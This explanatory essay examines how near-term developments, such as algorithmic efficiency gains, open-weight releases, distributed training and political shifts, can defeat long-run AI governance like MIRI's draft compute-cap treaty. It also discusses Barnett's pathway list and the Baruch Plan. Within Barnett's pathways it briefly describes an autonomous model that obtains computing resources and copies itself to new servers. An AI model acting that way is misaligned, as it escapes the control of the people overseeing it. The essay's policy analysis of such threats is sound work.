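# How near-term developments can undermine AI governance aimed at long-run outcomes

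## What are end-states and intermediate developments in AI governance?

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, company rules and institutions through which people try to steer how artificial intelligence is made and used. Much of it deals with problems that already exist, such as bias in hiring software or liability for a wrong diagnosis. Some of it looks further ahead, especially to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has yet built such a system, so a policy for its arrival has to keep working for years, perhaps decades, while technology and politics change. Those changes can cause the policy to fail even if its aim was right.

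### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a policy of this sort in unusual detail and includes the articles of a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and later presented the main paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

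The aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people can do it safely. Scher and colleagues think the wait could last decades. They don't specify the exact conditions for ending it, but suggest a few: a years-long record of solved problems in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence.

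The draft's central provision is a cap on training compute. Training is the automated process that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the process takes. The draft sets two compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government must report the run in advance, open the code and data to inspection, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would have immediately affected runs of a size developers were already carrying out. Scher and colleagues set the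 limit that low to leave a margin, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Enforcement relies on monitoring hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors can check its use. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so an unmonitored cluster could handle a small experiment, but a banned training run would be impractical. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Another article restricts research that would make general AI more capable, cut the cost of training it, or spread training across places that inspectors cannot monitor.

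An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A technical body under the Council could adjust the thresholds. In an emergency, it could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The parties would hold review conferences every three years. The treaty would have no expiry date, and a country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and first surrender or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or bomb the facilities of anyone who still tried to build superintelligence.

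### What has to stay true

Scher and colleagues believed that this scheme would work if governments adopted it soon. They also wrote that advances in AI could weaken it, and in their commentary on the articles they say which facts about 2025 must stay true for it to work.

It depends on frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, continuing to require thousands of expensive, specialised chips. It also depends on those chips continuing to come from very few places. In 2025 Nvidia designed the great majority of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors can monitor a supply chain that narrow, but would have far more trouble with a wide one. Scher and colleagues already noted that a Chinese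 supply chain was emerging.

The number of chips that a dangerous model requires depends in turn on algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute is needed for a given capability. It rises as researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a fixed level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, they fall about 100-fold in 4.2 years, so a model that needed 10^24 FLOP on the day of signing would then need only 10^22. Its training would have gone from the threshold for the ban to the threshold below which nothing is regulated, and 16 unmonitored chips could complete it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required operations about sevenfold on its own. The draft restricts research as well as hardware because the cap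 works only if the research ban does. Scher and colleagues take some comfort from the small number of people involved, since they put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000.

The treaty also distinguishes training a model from running it, which is called inference. It caps training but lets existing models run because, to Scher and colleagues, the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. If a model that could do so already existed at the time of signing, governments would have to police inference too, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder and more invasive. Inspectors must also be able to tell training from inference. They could with 2025 methods, because training needs much faster connections between chips. But Scher and colleagues already saw OpenAI's o-series models, which get better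 answers by using more inference compute (the computation each use takes), as an early sign that progress might come to depend less on large training runs.

Open-weight models are a further complication because their developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run or modify these models, and no treaty can recall the copies. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP threshold, many with open weights. The draft accepts that people will keep using these models and tries only to prevent large changes to them, by banning more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that predates the agreement. This is enough only if the copies in circulation remain harmless without large changes.

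Last, Washington and Beijing must both want the agreement and keep wanting it. Scher and colleagues concede that neither wanted it in 2025. Because each would hold a veto, an outdated threshold would stay in place if either stopped supporting the agreement.

### The basic terms

A policy's end-state is the long-run condition that its makers want to bring about or prevent. In the MIRI draft, the halt is a means to an end-state in which people build superintelligence only after they have learned to do so safely.

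An intermediate development is a technological, economic, political or social change that happens after a policy is adopted and before its end-state. Examples include a cheaper way of training models, the election of an American president hostile to the treaty, and a war over Taiwan. The last two need not involve AI.

A load-bearing assumption is a belief about the world that must hold for a plan to succeed. The term comes from the planning literature of RAND, an American policy research organisation. Many of the assumptions in a plan are not load-bearing. Scher and colleagues suspect that their treaty's limit of 16 chips may be too high and need lowering to 8, but the technical body could make that change and the treaty would continue. If ordinary home computers became sufficient to train a dangerous model, however, the treaty would fail wherever the limit was set, because inspectors would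 have to monitor people's own machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

### Attempts to define the period in between

Several researchers have tried to define the range between today's AI and its most extreme forms, using different measures.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) observed that most scholars of AI's effects worked on immediate matters such as privacy and liability, a smaller group worked on existential risk, and few studied what lay between. They proposed a boundary on each side of this middle range. In the near term, AI helps identifiable people and organisations, such as a doctor, a court or a stockbroker, with decisions they already make. The middle range begins when AI is applied on a scale that goes beyond those decisions. AI might take over a familiar function so extensively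 that the present decision-makers lose their power, steer outcomes that now emerge from markets and other processes that nobody controls, or do things that no one does at present. The middle range lasts as long as people keep substantial control over how AI is developed and deployed.

The boundary of scale helps show where existing kinds of rules would stop working. If software advises a doctor, a legislature can still write liability rules for the doctor and the hospital. But one possibility that Parson and colleagues list is AI that coordinates economic activity on a larger scale than any present company. It would do work that markets now do, where no single party makes the decision, so there would be nobody to hold responsible under rules written for hospitals. The AI would not need to be superintelligent for this to happen. Parson and colleagues also expect large shifts of power among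 companies and public institutions in the middle range. Long before AI escaped human control, such a shift would affect a treaty that depends on governments to enforce it.

Intermediate developments are also the hardest to study, as Parson (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, a follow-up under the same title. Anyone can observe immediate effects. One can at least reason deductively about an extreme end-point, by stipulating what the technology can do and assuming that this outweighs all social and political conditions. Intermediate developments can't be observed yet, and social and political conditions matter too much in them to assume away.

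Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) found that people who speak of "near-term" and "long-term" AI often have different measures in mind. As summarised in GCRI's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, his 2020 paper considers six dimensions along which one could define the periods:

- calendar years
- how feasible or ambitious the AI is
- how certain it is that people can or will build it
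- how capable it is
- how large its effects are
- how urgent the challenges are

Discussions of near-term AI tend to stress feasibility and certainty, while discussions of long-term AI tend to stress capability and impact, so the two terms belong to different scales. For example, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) borrows Baum's definitions, in which near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to deployment, long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI is loosely whatever falls between. Under these definitions, a human-level AI with a clear path to deployment would be both near-term and long-term.

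The MIRI draft schedules a review every three years, but reviewers need to catch changes in AI capability, which don't follow a fixed schedule. A review would be a formality if little had changed, but it could come too late after three years like those in which language models went from poor conversation to answering hard exam questions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may have to be shorter.

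Baum also proposed a "medium-term AI hypothesis", which holds that there is an intermediate period in which AI and the social issues around it are "important from both presentist and futurist perspectives". Presentists want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists want it to go to AI that could transform the world. If the hypothesis holds, the two camps have common ground however their dispute over priorities is resolved. Baum examined it in four domains, with mixed results. It looked fairly strong for governance institutions, because a body founded for today's AI can last long enough to shape how far more advanced systems are handled. It also looked fairly strong for the military and national security, where some communities already follow long-term AI. He could not tell whether it holds for collective action or corporate development. The corporate case depends largely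 on whether companies will have a financial incentive to develop the precursors of long-term AI.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) distinguishes when a capability arrives from when it has its impact, and places each on a spectrum. This distinction is more directly relevant to policy design. An algorithm already in use could entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, and applications that need large amounts of data could slowly change what people expect of privacy. In both cases, the full effect would come long after the capability.

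An open-weight model that a company released in 2025, and that evaluators found harmless, could become much better at a dangerous task years later if someone discovers a better way to prompt it. Nobody would have crossed a threshold, because no new training took place, and a regulator who tracked only new models would miss the change. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues foresee this possibility and would have the technical body watch for better prompting methods as well as better models.

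None of these schemes quite matches the idea of an intermediate development, because whether a change counts as one depends on the policy in question. If someone discovered a cheap way to train models across scattered small clusters, that would be an intermediate development for a treaty already in force, but for a treaty still under negotiation it would be one of the conditions the drafters had to take into account. An intermediate development can also be small. A modest improvement in networking equipment might do nothing that Parson and colleagues would place in their middle range, yet still blur the difference between training and inference that inspectors rely on.

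### Three neighbouring problems

Some objections to a policy are about its aim. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American technological lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. A critic might think these drawbacks too serious, or the danger of superintelligence too small, to justify the treaty. That objection may be right, and it would stand even if every assumption in the draft held for fifty years. But it concerns whether to adopt the policy at all, which requires different arguments from whether the policy would survive later developments.

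A policy can also be late. Scher and colleagues argue for early action partly because chips spread and governments may build secret facilities while diplomats wait. If someone trains a dangerous model in March and the treaty takes effect in June, the treaty was late. If the treaty takes effect first, and a new method later puts such a model within reach of people whom the inspectors cannot find, an intermediate development has defeated it. Acting sooner prevents lateness but does not help a treaty that rests on a false assumption about the following decade. Some cases are borderline. Scher and colleagues expect secure remote chip monitoring to take two to five more years to develop, and a treaty that relied on it from the first day would be early in one respect and late in another. Their draft avoids this by starting with on-site inspectors.

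The third related concept is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, control is easy, but nobody can foresee the effects well enough to know what to control. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Parson and colleagues describe the same tension in AI, and add that as a technology spreads, it creates groups with an interest in its continuing unhindered. They regard the tension as a real difficulty but not an absolute law.

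Collingridge's dilemma concerns when to act, while intermediate developments affect what happens to a policy after someone has acted. The two are connected because the earlier a government moves to avoid entrenchment, the more it has to rely on assumptions in place of knowledge. Scher and colleagues, for example, call many of the numbers in their draft best guesses. Collingridge's answer was to proceed by trial and error, with flexible technologies and small steps, so that mistakes do little harm and people learn from them quickly. That could work for a compute threshold, which a technical body can correct, but not for the end-state as MIRI's authors conceive it, since they hold that even one premature superintelligence, anywhere, would be too many.

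## How can a near-term development defeat a sound long-run policy?

A government may choose the right long-run goal and a policy that would reach it if the world stayed as it is. A near-term development can still defeat that policy in at least five ways. It can make what a rule measures a poor indicator of danger, remove the means of enforcement, change whose consent is needed or what those parties want, cause permanent harm before the policy's main provisions apply, or use up the public's willingness to act. A real failure may combine several of these problems, but each calls for a different remedy.

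### The measure stops tracking the danger

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before training it, so legislators regulate something they can measure, such as training compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute thresholds, defends compute on these grounds as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk.

Legislators may attach duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute because, at the time, the dangerous models are above that threshold. Developers then learn to get more capability from the same compute, or to add capability after training. Eventually some models below the threshold are as dangerous as the ones the legislators had in mind, but the duties do not apply to them, even though nobody has broken or repealed the rule. Political scientists call this policy drift. A standard example is the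 American minimum wage, which Congress did not index to inflation, so it buys less whenever prices rise and Congress does not raise it.

OpenAI's 2025 models are evidence that the most capable model need not be the one trained with the most compute, at least for a while, which makes training compute a less reliable proxy for capability. GPT-5 did better than its predecessor GPT-4.5 on many tasks although it probably took less compute to train, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Until about September 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, than for the post-training that refines it. New post-training methods for reasoning then let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing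 performance. In the article's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate and expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more compute again. It does not claim that GPT-5 fell below any legal threshold.

Developers can also exploit this gap deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capability while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of inference compute. None of the threshold regimes the paper compares, including the EU AI Act with its 10^25 FLOP threshold, attaches any duty to inference. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) draws on complex systems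 theory to argue that such behaviour is normal, because companies under competitive pressure adapt to whatever categories a regulator writes. Compliance can therefore rise while the harm moves elsewhere.

### The means of enforcement disappear

Officials can lose the ability to act on a measure that is still accurate. AI rules are usually enforced at a few places where someone can inspect activity or cut off access, such as a chip factory, a large data centre or the servers of a company that runs a model. The rules work because everyone who wants the capability has to go through one of those places. Once people can get it elsewhere, the rules remain law, but officials can't find most of the violations.

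A law might require AI companies to refuse requests for help with writing malware. A company can comply while the capable models run on its own servers, where it can filter requests, but it can't filter what people ask a model running on their own machines. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, and concludes that new frontier capabilities will probably be widely available and unrestricted within a year.

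That estimate of the lag comes from general tests, such as exam questions and users' votes, so small open models might catch up more slowly at writing malware. If they do catch up, defining the forbidden requests more carefully would not help, because the law's wording is not the problem.

### The necessary parties change

Some policies need particular governments to keep consenting. A government signs an agreement because it prefers it to the alternatives, but that preference can change when an election replaces its leaders or when the country gains or loses a technological lead. A government with a veto, which the United States and China would each have under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, can then block every update and let the agreement go out of date without withdrawing.

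A country's AI policy can depend heavily on who is in office, as American politics in November 2026 shows. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that President Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's preferred name for AI.) The article also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A government that shared her view might sign a treaty that a government with Trump's view would leave.

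Governments may also accept one restriction while refusing another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that on the same trip, Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA noted that neither side put this into a written statement. Bessent added that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Keeping humans in military decisions doesn't require either country to slow down, but a cap on training would. A government that regards its lead as a defence therefore has a reason to refuse a cap, though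 it might think differently if it lost the lead.

### An irreversible act comes first

Under many policies, the government monitors AI now and plans to restrict it once the danger is clearer. These policies assume that the harm will still be preventable by then.

A law might let a regulator forbid the release of any model that has shown a dangerous ability. A company could publish the weights of a model that has shown none, and a year later someone could find a cheap modification that gives the model such an ability. The regulator would then have grounds to forbid the release, but thousands of people would already have copies. Although the law was in force throughout, the regulator could not use it until there was evidence of danger, and by then the release could not be undone.

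Markets can also produce lock-in without any single act causing it. Paz gives market dominance and infrastructure as examples of developments that can become impossible to undo, and concludes that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content.

### Public support runs out early

People who foresee a distant danger have to persuade officials before it is visible. Officials and voters then judge the warnings by what happens next. If an expected breakthrough disappoints, or an early rule is costly and prevents no visible harm, they may conclude that the warnings were false. Fewer officials then listen when the same people repeat the warnings later with better evidence.

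Something like the start of this process happened in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people found it disappointing. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) was imminent a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". The essay *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes him and objects that a claim about the next few years was being used to set policy as if AGI were decades away. Another essay, *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment*, argues that the launch was handled so badly that it could lead Washington to wrongly conclude that progress had stalled, even though at least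 two of the models released under the GPT-5 name were the best in their class.

Sacks did have a narrower point, which was that one model looked unlikely to dominate the others because five American companies were competing closely. He added that this could change. It is also unclear whether the launch changed any decision, since both advisers might have opposed regulation anyway.

Premature restrictions could also use up support. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that favours being able to restrain AI, lists the concern that badly designed restraint could cause backlash or polarisation without making anyone safer. This makes irreversible acts harder to guard against, because the obvious precaution is to restrict early, when the public has seen the least evidence of danger and has the least patience with the drawbacks of restriction.

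### Barnett's list of pathways

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) goes through the developments that could defeat one policy. Peter Barnett asks whether governments that came to see frontier AI as unacceptably risky could still restrain it. He works at MIRI, co-wrote its draft treaty, and presented the paper at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

Barnett's answer assumes that restraint would take the form of a regime modelled on the draft treaty, with the same cap on training compute, monitored data centres, chip tracking, research restrictions and international verification. People could still run today's models, because he doesn't consider any of them catastrophically dangerous.

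He defines that term broadly to include models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. He wants governments to step in before anyone trains one, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), while running it takes only a few.

No such regime exists, so the policy at risk is the one governments have in effect adopted, which is to wait and restrain AI later if they must. This policy relies on optionality, meaning that governments can still choose a policy when they know more. All of Barnett's pathways are intermediate developments for a policy of waiting, including those that would happen before anyone signed a treaty. He argues that the pathways should also concern governments that only want to slow or steer AI, since they would need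 nearly the same monitoring. The analysis is less relevant to governance through legal liability or company reporting.

The table lists his 15 pathways in four groups, with his rating of how reversible each one is and the other pathways he thinks it may directly cause.

| Group | Pathway | Reversibility | May directly cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments can't track existing chips | Difficult | Development of a dangerous model |
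| Hardware | Governments can't track new chip production | Difficult | Development of a dangerous model |
| Hardware | Someone subverts hardware monitoring | Reversible | Development of a dangerous model; refusal of verification |
| Threshold erosion | Distributed training | Difficult | Development of a dangerous model |
| Threshold erosion | Continued algorithmic progress | Almost impossible | Development of a dangerous model |
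| Threshold erosion | New paradigms and inference scaling | Almost impossible | Development of a dangerous model |
| Threshold erosion | Research restrictions fail | Difficult | Distributed training; algorithmic progress; new paradigms |
| Dangerous models | Development of a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Release of a dangerous model; release of an autonomous model |
| Dangerous models | Release of a dangerous model | Almost impossible | None |
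| Dangerous models | Release of an autonomous model | Almost impossible | None |
| Political feasibility | Society depends on AI or the public supports it | Difficult | None |
| Political feasibility | AI companies gain influence | Reversible | None |
| Political feasibility | States refuse international verification | Reversible | Failure of research restrictions; development of a dangerous model |
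| Political feasibility | Weak deterrence and enforcement | Reversible | Failure of research restrictions |
| Political feasibility | Geopolitical changes | Difficult | Development of a dangerous model |

**Hardware.** Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so governments could find most of it. Barnett worries about the amount they would miss, because even a small share of the total could be enough for one large secret training run. Smuggled chips leave few records, governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips first, and armed forces may refuse to open their data centres. He thinks new chips would be easier to track than chips already sold, since few factories can make them and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Someone might also defeat the monitoring inside declared data centres, or rivals might suspect that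 someone had. Either could leave governments with no option they trust except switching the chips off.

Several developments could make a compute threshold less effective. In distributed training, many small clusters train one model together. If this became practical for dangerous models, each cluster could be small enough to escape monitoring even though the whole run was far above the threshold. Governments could lower the permitted cluster size or search internet traffic for signs of such runs, but both are more intrusive, and a competent adversary might evade the search. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for training, in the extreme case to a single consumer GPU. An entirely new way of building AI might also need far less compute. Inference scaling, which means running a model for longer to get better results, could make a permitted model dangerous, though Barnett notes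 that this may take so much compute that only clusters governments already monitor could do it. Research restrictions are meant to slow these developments. Governments could track and interview the fairly small number of researchers able to advance the frontier, but those researchers might move to an uncooperative country, and the interviews would achieve little if AI systems did the research.

**Dangerous models.** Once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments have to control inference as well as training. Deleting the model doesn't remove that need, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, the model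 could very likely run on clusters too small for inspectors to monitor. An autonomous model able to obtain computing resources and copy itself to new servers would be even harder to stop, although Barnett adds that some models that spread this way might be far from dangerous.

**Political feasibility.** Restraint could become harder to enact if people come to depend on AI at work, in the armed forces and in private life, and if investors stake large sums on further progress. AI companies will lobby against restraint and may use their own systems to persuade the public. Rival governments may refuse intrusive inspections or be unwilling to punish violations. AI development may spread to more countries, or the United States and China may go to war. Barnett gives reasons for doubt here too. Job losses could turn the public against AI. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive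 inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI programmes would probably also be willing to enforce the rules on others.

### Links between the pathways

Eight of the 15 pathways in Barnett's table may directly cause the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, more than for any other outcome. He also marks pathways that would worsen the effects of others without causing them. Untracked chips, for example, make distributed training and algorithmic progress more harmful because the new methods can be used on more hardware. Eight pathways make states' refusal of verification worse, and a ninth, subverted monitoring, could cause it outright.

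Some of these problems make each other worse. If governments suspect that monitoring doesn't work, they may refuse inspections, and without inspections the weakness in monitoring does more damage. Distributed training and algorithmic progress also add to each other's effects. For instance, a training run that needs less compute is easier to spread over small clusters.

Barnett rates five pathways as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The five are algorithmic progress, new paradigms and all three pathways that concern dangerous models. Three of the four reversible ones are political. But because the pathways are linked, a reversible failure can have irreversible results. Weak enforcement is reversible, yet in his table it may cause research restrictions to fail, which may allow further algorithmic progress. That progress may lead to a dangerous model and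 then to its release. Even if a government restored enforcement within a year, it could not undo the spread of methods that researchers had published in the meantime.

These ratings and links are Barnett's judgments. He gives no probability for any pathway and no criterion for separating "difficult" from "almost impossible". A single rating can also cover different situations. In the table, he rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but he writes in the text that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible, while governments could undo the hiding of chips in secret facilities with enough political support.

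Barnett says that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could reply that, for the same reason, nobody can show that such a point is close. Barnett's list also deliberately covers only what would make restraint harder, and not what might make it easier, such as an accident that alarmed several governments at once. It has no separate pathway for warnings that lose their credibility.

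### How several small risks add up

A policy that fails if any one of several assumptions is false can be fragile even if each assumption is fairly safe. A simple calculation shows how fragile such a policy can be. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real policy.

Suppose a policy depends on five assumptions, each with a 5 percent chance of failing in any year, and the policy fails if any one of them does. If the failures are independent, the policy survives one year with probability 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. Over eight years there are 40 chances for an assumption to fail, so the policy survives with probability 0.95^40, or about 13 percent. Each assumption has a 0.95^8, or about 66 percent, chance of holding for all eight years, so an official who examined them one at a time might not notice that the policy would probably fail.

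The result is very different if the assumptions fail together. Suppose only one event, such as a collapse in relations between Washington and Beijing, could break any of them, and it would break all five. If that event has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the policy has about a 66 percent chance of surviving eight years (0.95^8), although each assumption is as risky as before. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. If half of each assumption's risk comes from the shared event and half from a cause of its own, there are six possible causes of failure, each with about half the original risk. The policy then has about a 29 percent chance of surviving eight years (0.95^24).

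Repairing failed assumptions also greatly improves a policy's chance of survival. Suppose failures are independent again, but officials notice and repair four out of five failures before the policy collapses. The chance that an assumption fails for good in a given year drops from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the policy survives eight years with probability 0.99^40, about 67 percent instead of 13 percent. If officials cannot repair two of the five assumptions, the figure drops to 0.99^24 × 0.95^16, about 35 percent. Reversibility therefore matters a great deal in a list like Barnett's.

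Repair helps less when one event breaks everything, because officials then have to make five repairs at once. If each repair has an independent 80 percent chance of success, all five succeed only about 33 percent of the time. Repair then raises the policy's chance of surviving eight years from 66 percent to about 76 percent.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that one failure causes another. This matters only if failures can be repaired, because otherwise the first one ends the policy. Officials who fix the first problem may find that it has already caused a second, so 67 percent would be too optimistic for a policy whose assumptions are linked like the pathways in Barnett's table. The chance of failure is also unlikely to stay the same every year, and is presumably higher when the technology is changing quickly.

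### When is an intermediate development to blame?

After a policy has failed, it's easy to blame whatever happened shortly before. To attribute the failure to an intermediate development, one should be able to answer yes to three questions:

1. Did the policy depend on the assumption?
2. Did a later development falsify it?
3. Would the policy otherwise have survived?

The first question is whether the policy depended on the assumption. The second draws on Dewar's distinction in *Assumption-Based Planning* between vulnerable assumptions, which future events could overturn, and broken ones, which events have already overturned.

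It can be hard to tell whether a policy depends on an assumption, because planners leave most of their assumptions unstated. Dewar describes advising a manufacturer in late 2000 whose plans seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. This surprised the head of planning, and the market turned down before the company had fully considered that the boom might end. Whichever assumption failed will also tend to look essential in hindsight. One check is to ask whether officials could have changed the policy to work without that assumption, as the technical body in the MIRI draft could by lowering the chip limit.

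The second question excludes assumptions that were false from the start. Reasoning models, which gain capability from post-training and longer inference, had appeared by late 2024. If legislators passed a law in 2026 that assumed capability comes only from pre-training, its failure would result from a drafting mistake rather than a later development.

The third question is usually the hardest, because nobody can rerun events without the development. Suppose a country adopts a compute threshold, cheaper training methods soon make it ineffective, and a year later a new majority repeals the law to keep its promise of less regulation. The cheaper methods falsified an assumption behind the law and made it useless for a year, but they don't explain the repeal, which would have happened anyway. Analysts can look for evidence in the reasons legislators gave for the repeal, or in similar laws in countries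 where the majority did not change.

The test can also be too strict when applied to one development at a time. If cheaper training and the new majority would each have been enough to defeat the law, removing only one would not have saved it, so the answer to the third question is no for both. The analyst should then ask whether the law would have survived if neither had happened.

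## What happened to earlier technology treaties when conditions changed?

Some past attempts by governments to control dangerous technologies are old enough that we know how they turned out. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which never took effect. SALT I limited missile launchers from 1972, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept to it while their arsenals grew. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has remained in force through almost forty years of new evidence and new chemicals. Under the three-question test for whether an intermediate development is to blame, the two nuclear cases are weaker examples than they first appear.

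### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up. His proposal built on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that spring. The group didn't believe inspectors could police national atomic programmes, so it wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries would keep safer activities such as research reactors. Any dangerous plant run by someone else would then be a warning in itself. Baruch left more of the mining to private companies and added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto.

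The plan made some allowance for technical change. Baruch said in his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that the line between dangerous and safe activities was "not hard and fast" and that new discoveries might require the Authority to move it. The Authority would do its own research on explosives so that it knew where the line should be. At least one technical assumption was wrong. The Acheson-Lilienthal group expected to "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a weapon, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that this is impossible. The Authority might have discovered this and adapted, but it was never created.

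The main dispute was about the order of events. Baruch proposed a sequence without dates, in which the Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium. Once controls and penalties were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its remaining know-how.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that American officials had already argued about these stages among themselves. Vannevar Bush, the wartime research director, observed that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. He reasoned that introducing control in a single step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out to show where Americans would stand if someone double-crossed them.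 The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust into the plan. They reluctantly added a section on stages but left the schedule to later negotiation.

The order of these steps looked like a trap to the Soviets. The survey would reveal their resources while the Americans still had their bombs and could still walk away, an option Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a hidden American veto. It could also show the Americans what to attack. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the plan asked them to show both first. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and work out enforcement afterwards, subject to the Security Council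 veto. Under either proposal, one side would have to give up its main protection before it knew whether the other would comply.

Neither side changed its position in the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 31 December, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made adoption impossible. The plan had effectively failed by early 1947, although talks continued until November 1949.

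The Baruch Plan had failed more than two years before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the test can't explain the failure. But the Soviet weapons programme was already under way when the plan was proposed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, dates his crash programme to August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up a bomb of his own. If he was right, the plan's most important assumption, that Moscow could be persuaded to consent, was already false when Baruch presented it.

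The growing rivalry is a more plausible cause, but much of it also came early. By the end of March 1946, a Soviet spy ring had come to light, Soviet troops had overstayed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill had given his "Iron Curtain" speech. Relations got even worse during the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. For instance, any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would probably have looked like a mortal threat to Stalin. Many American officials also felt little need for a deal because they expected to keep their monopoly for years, and one war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956.

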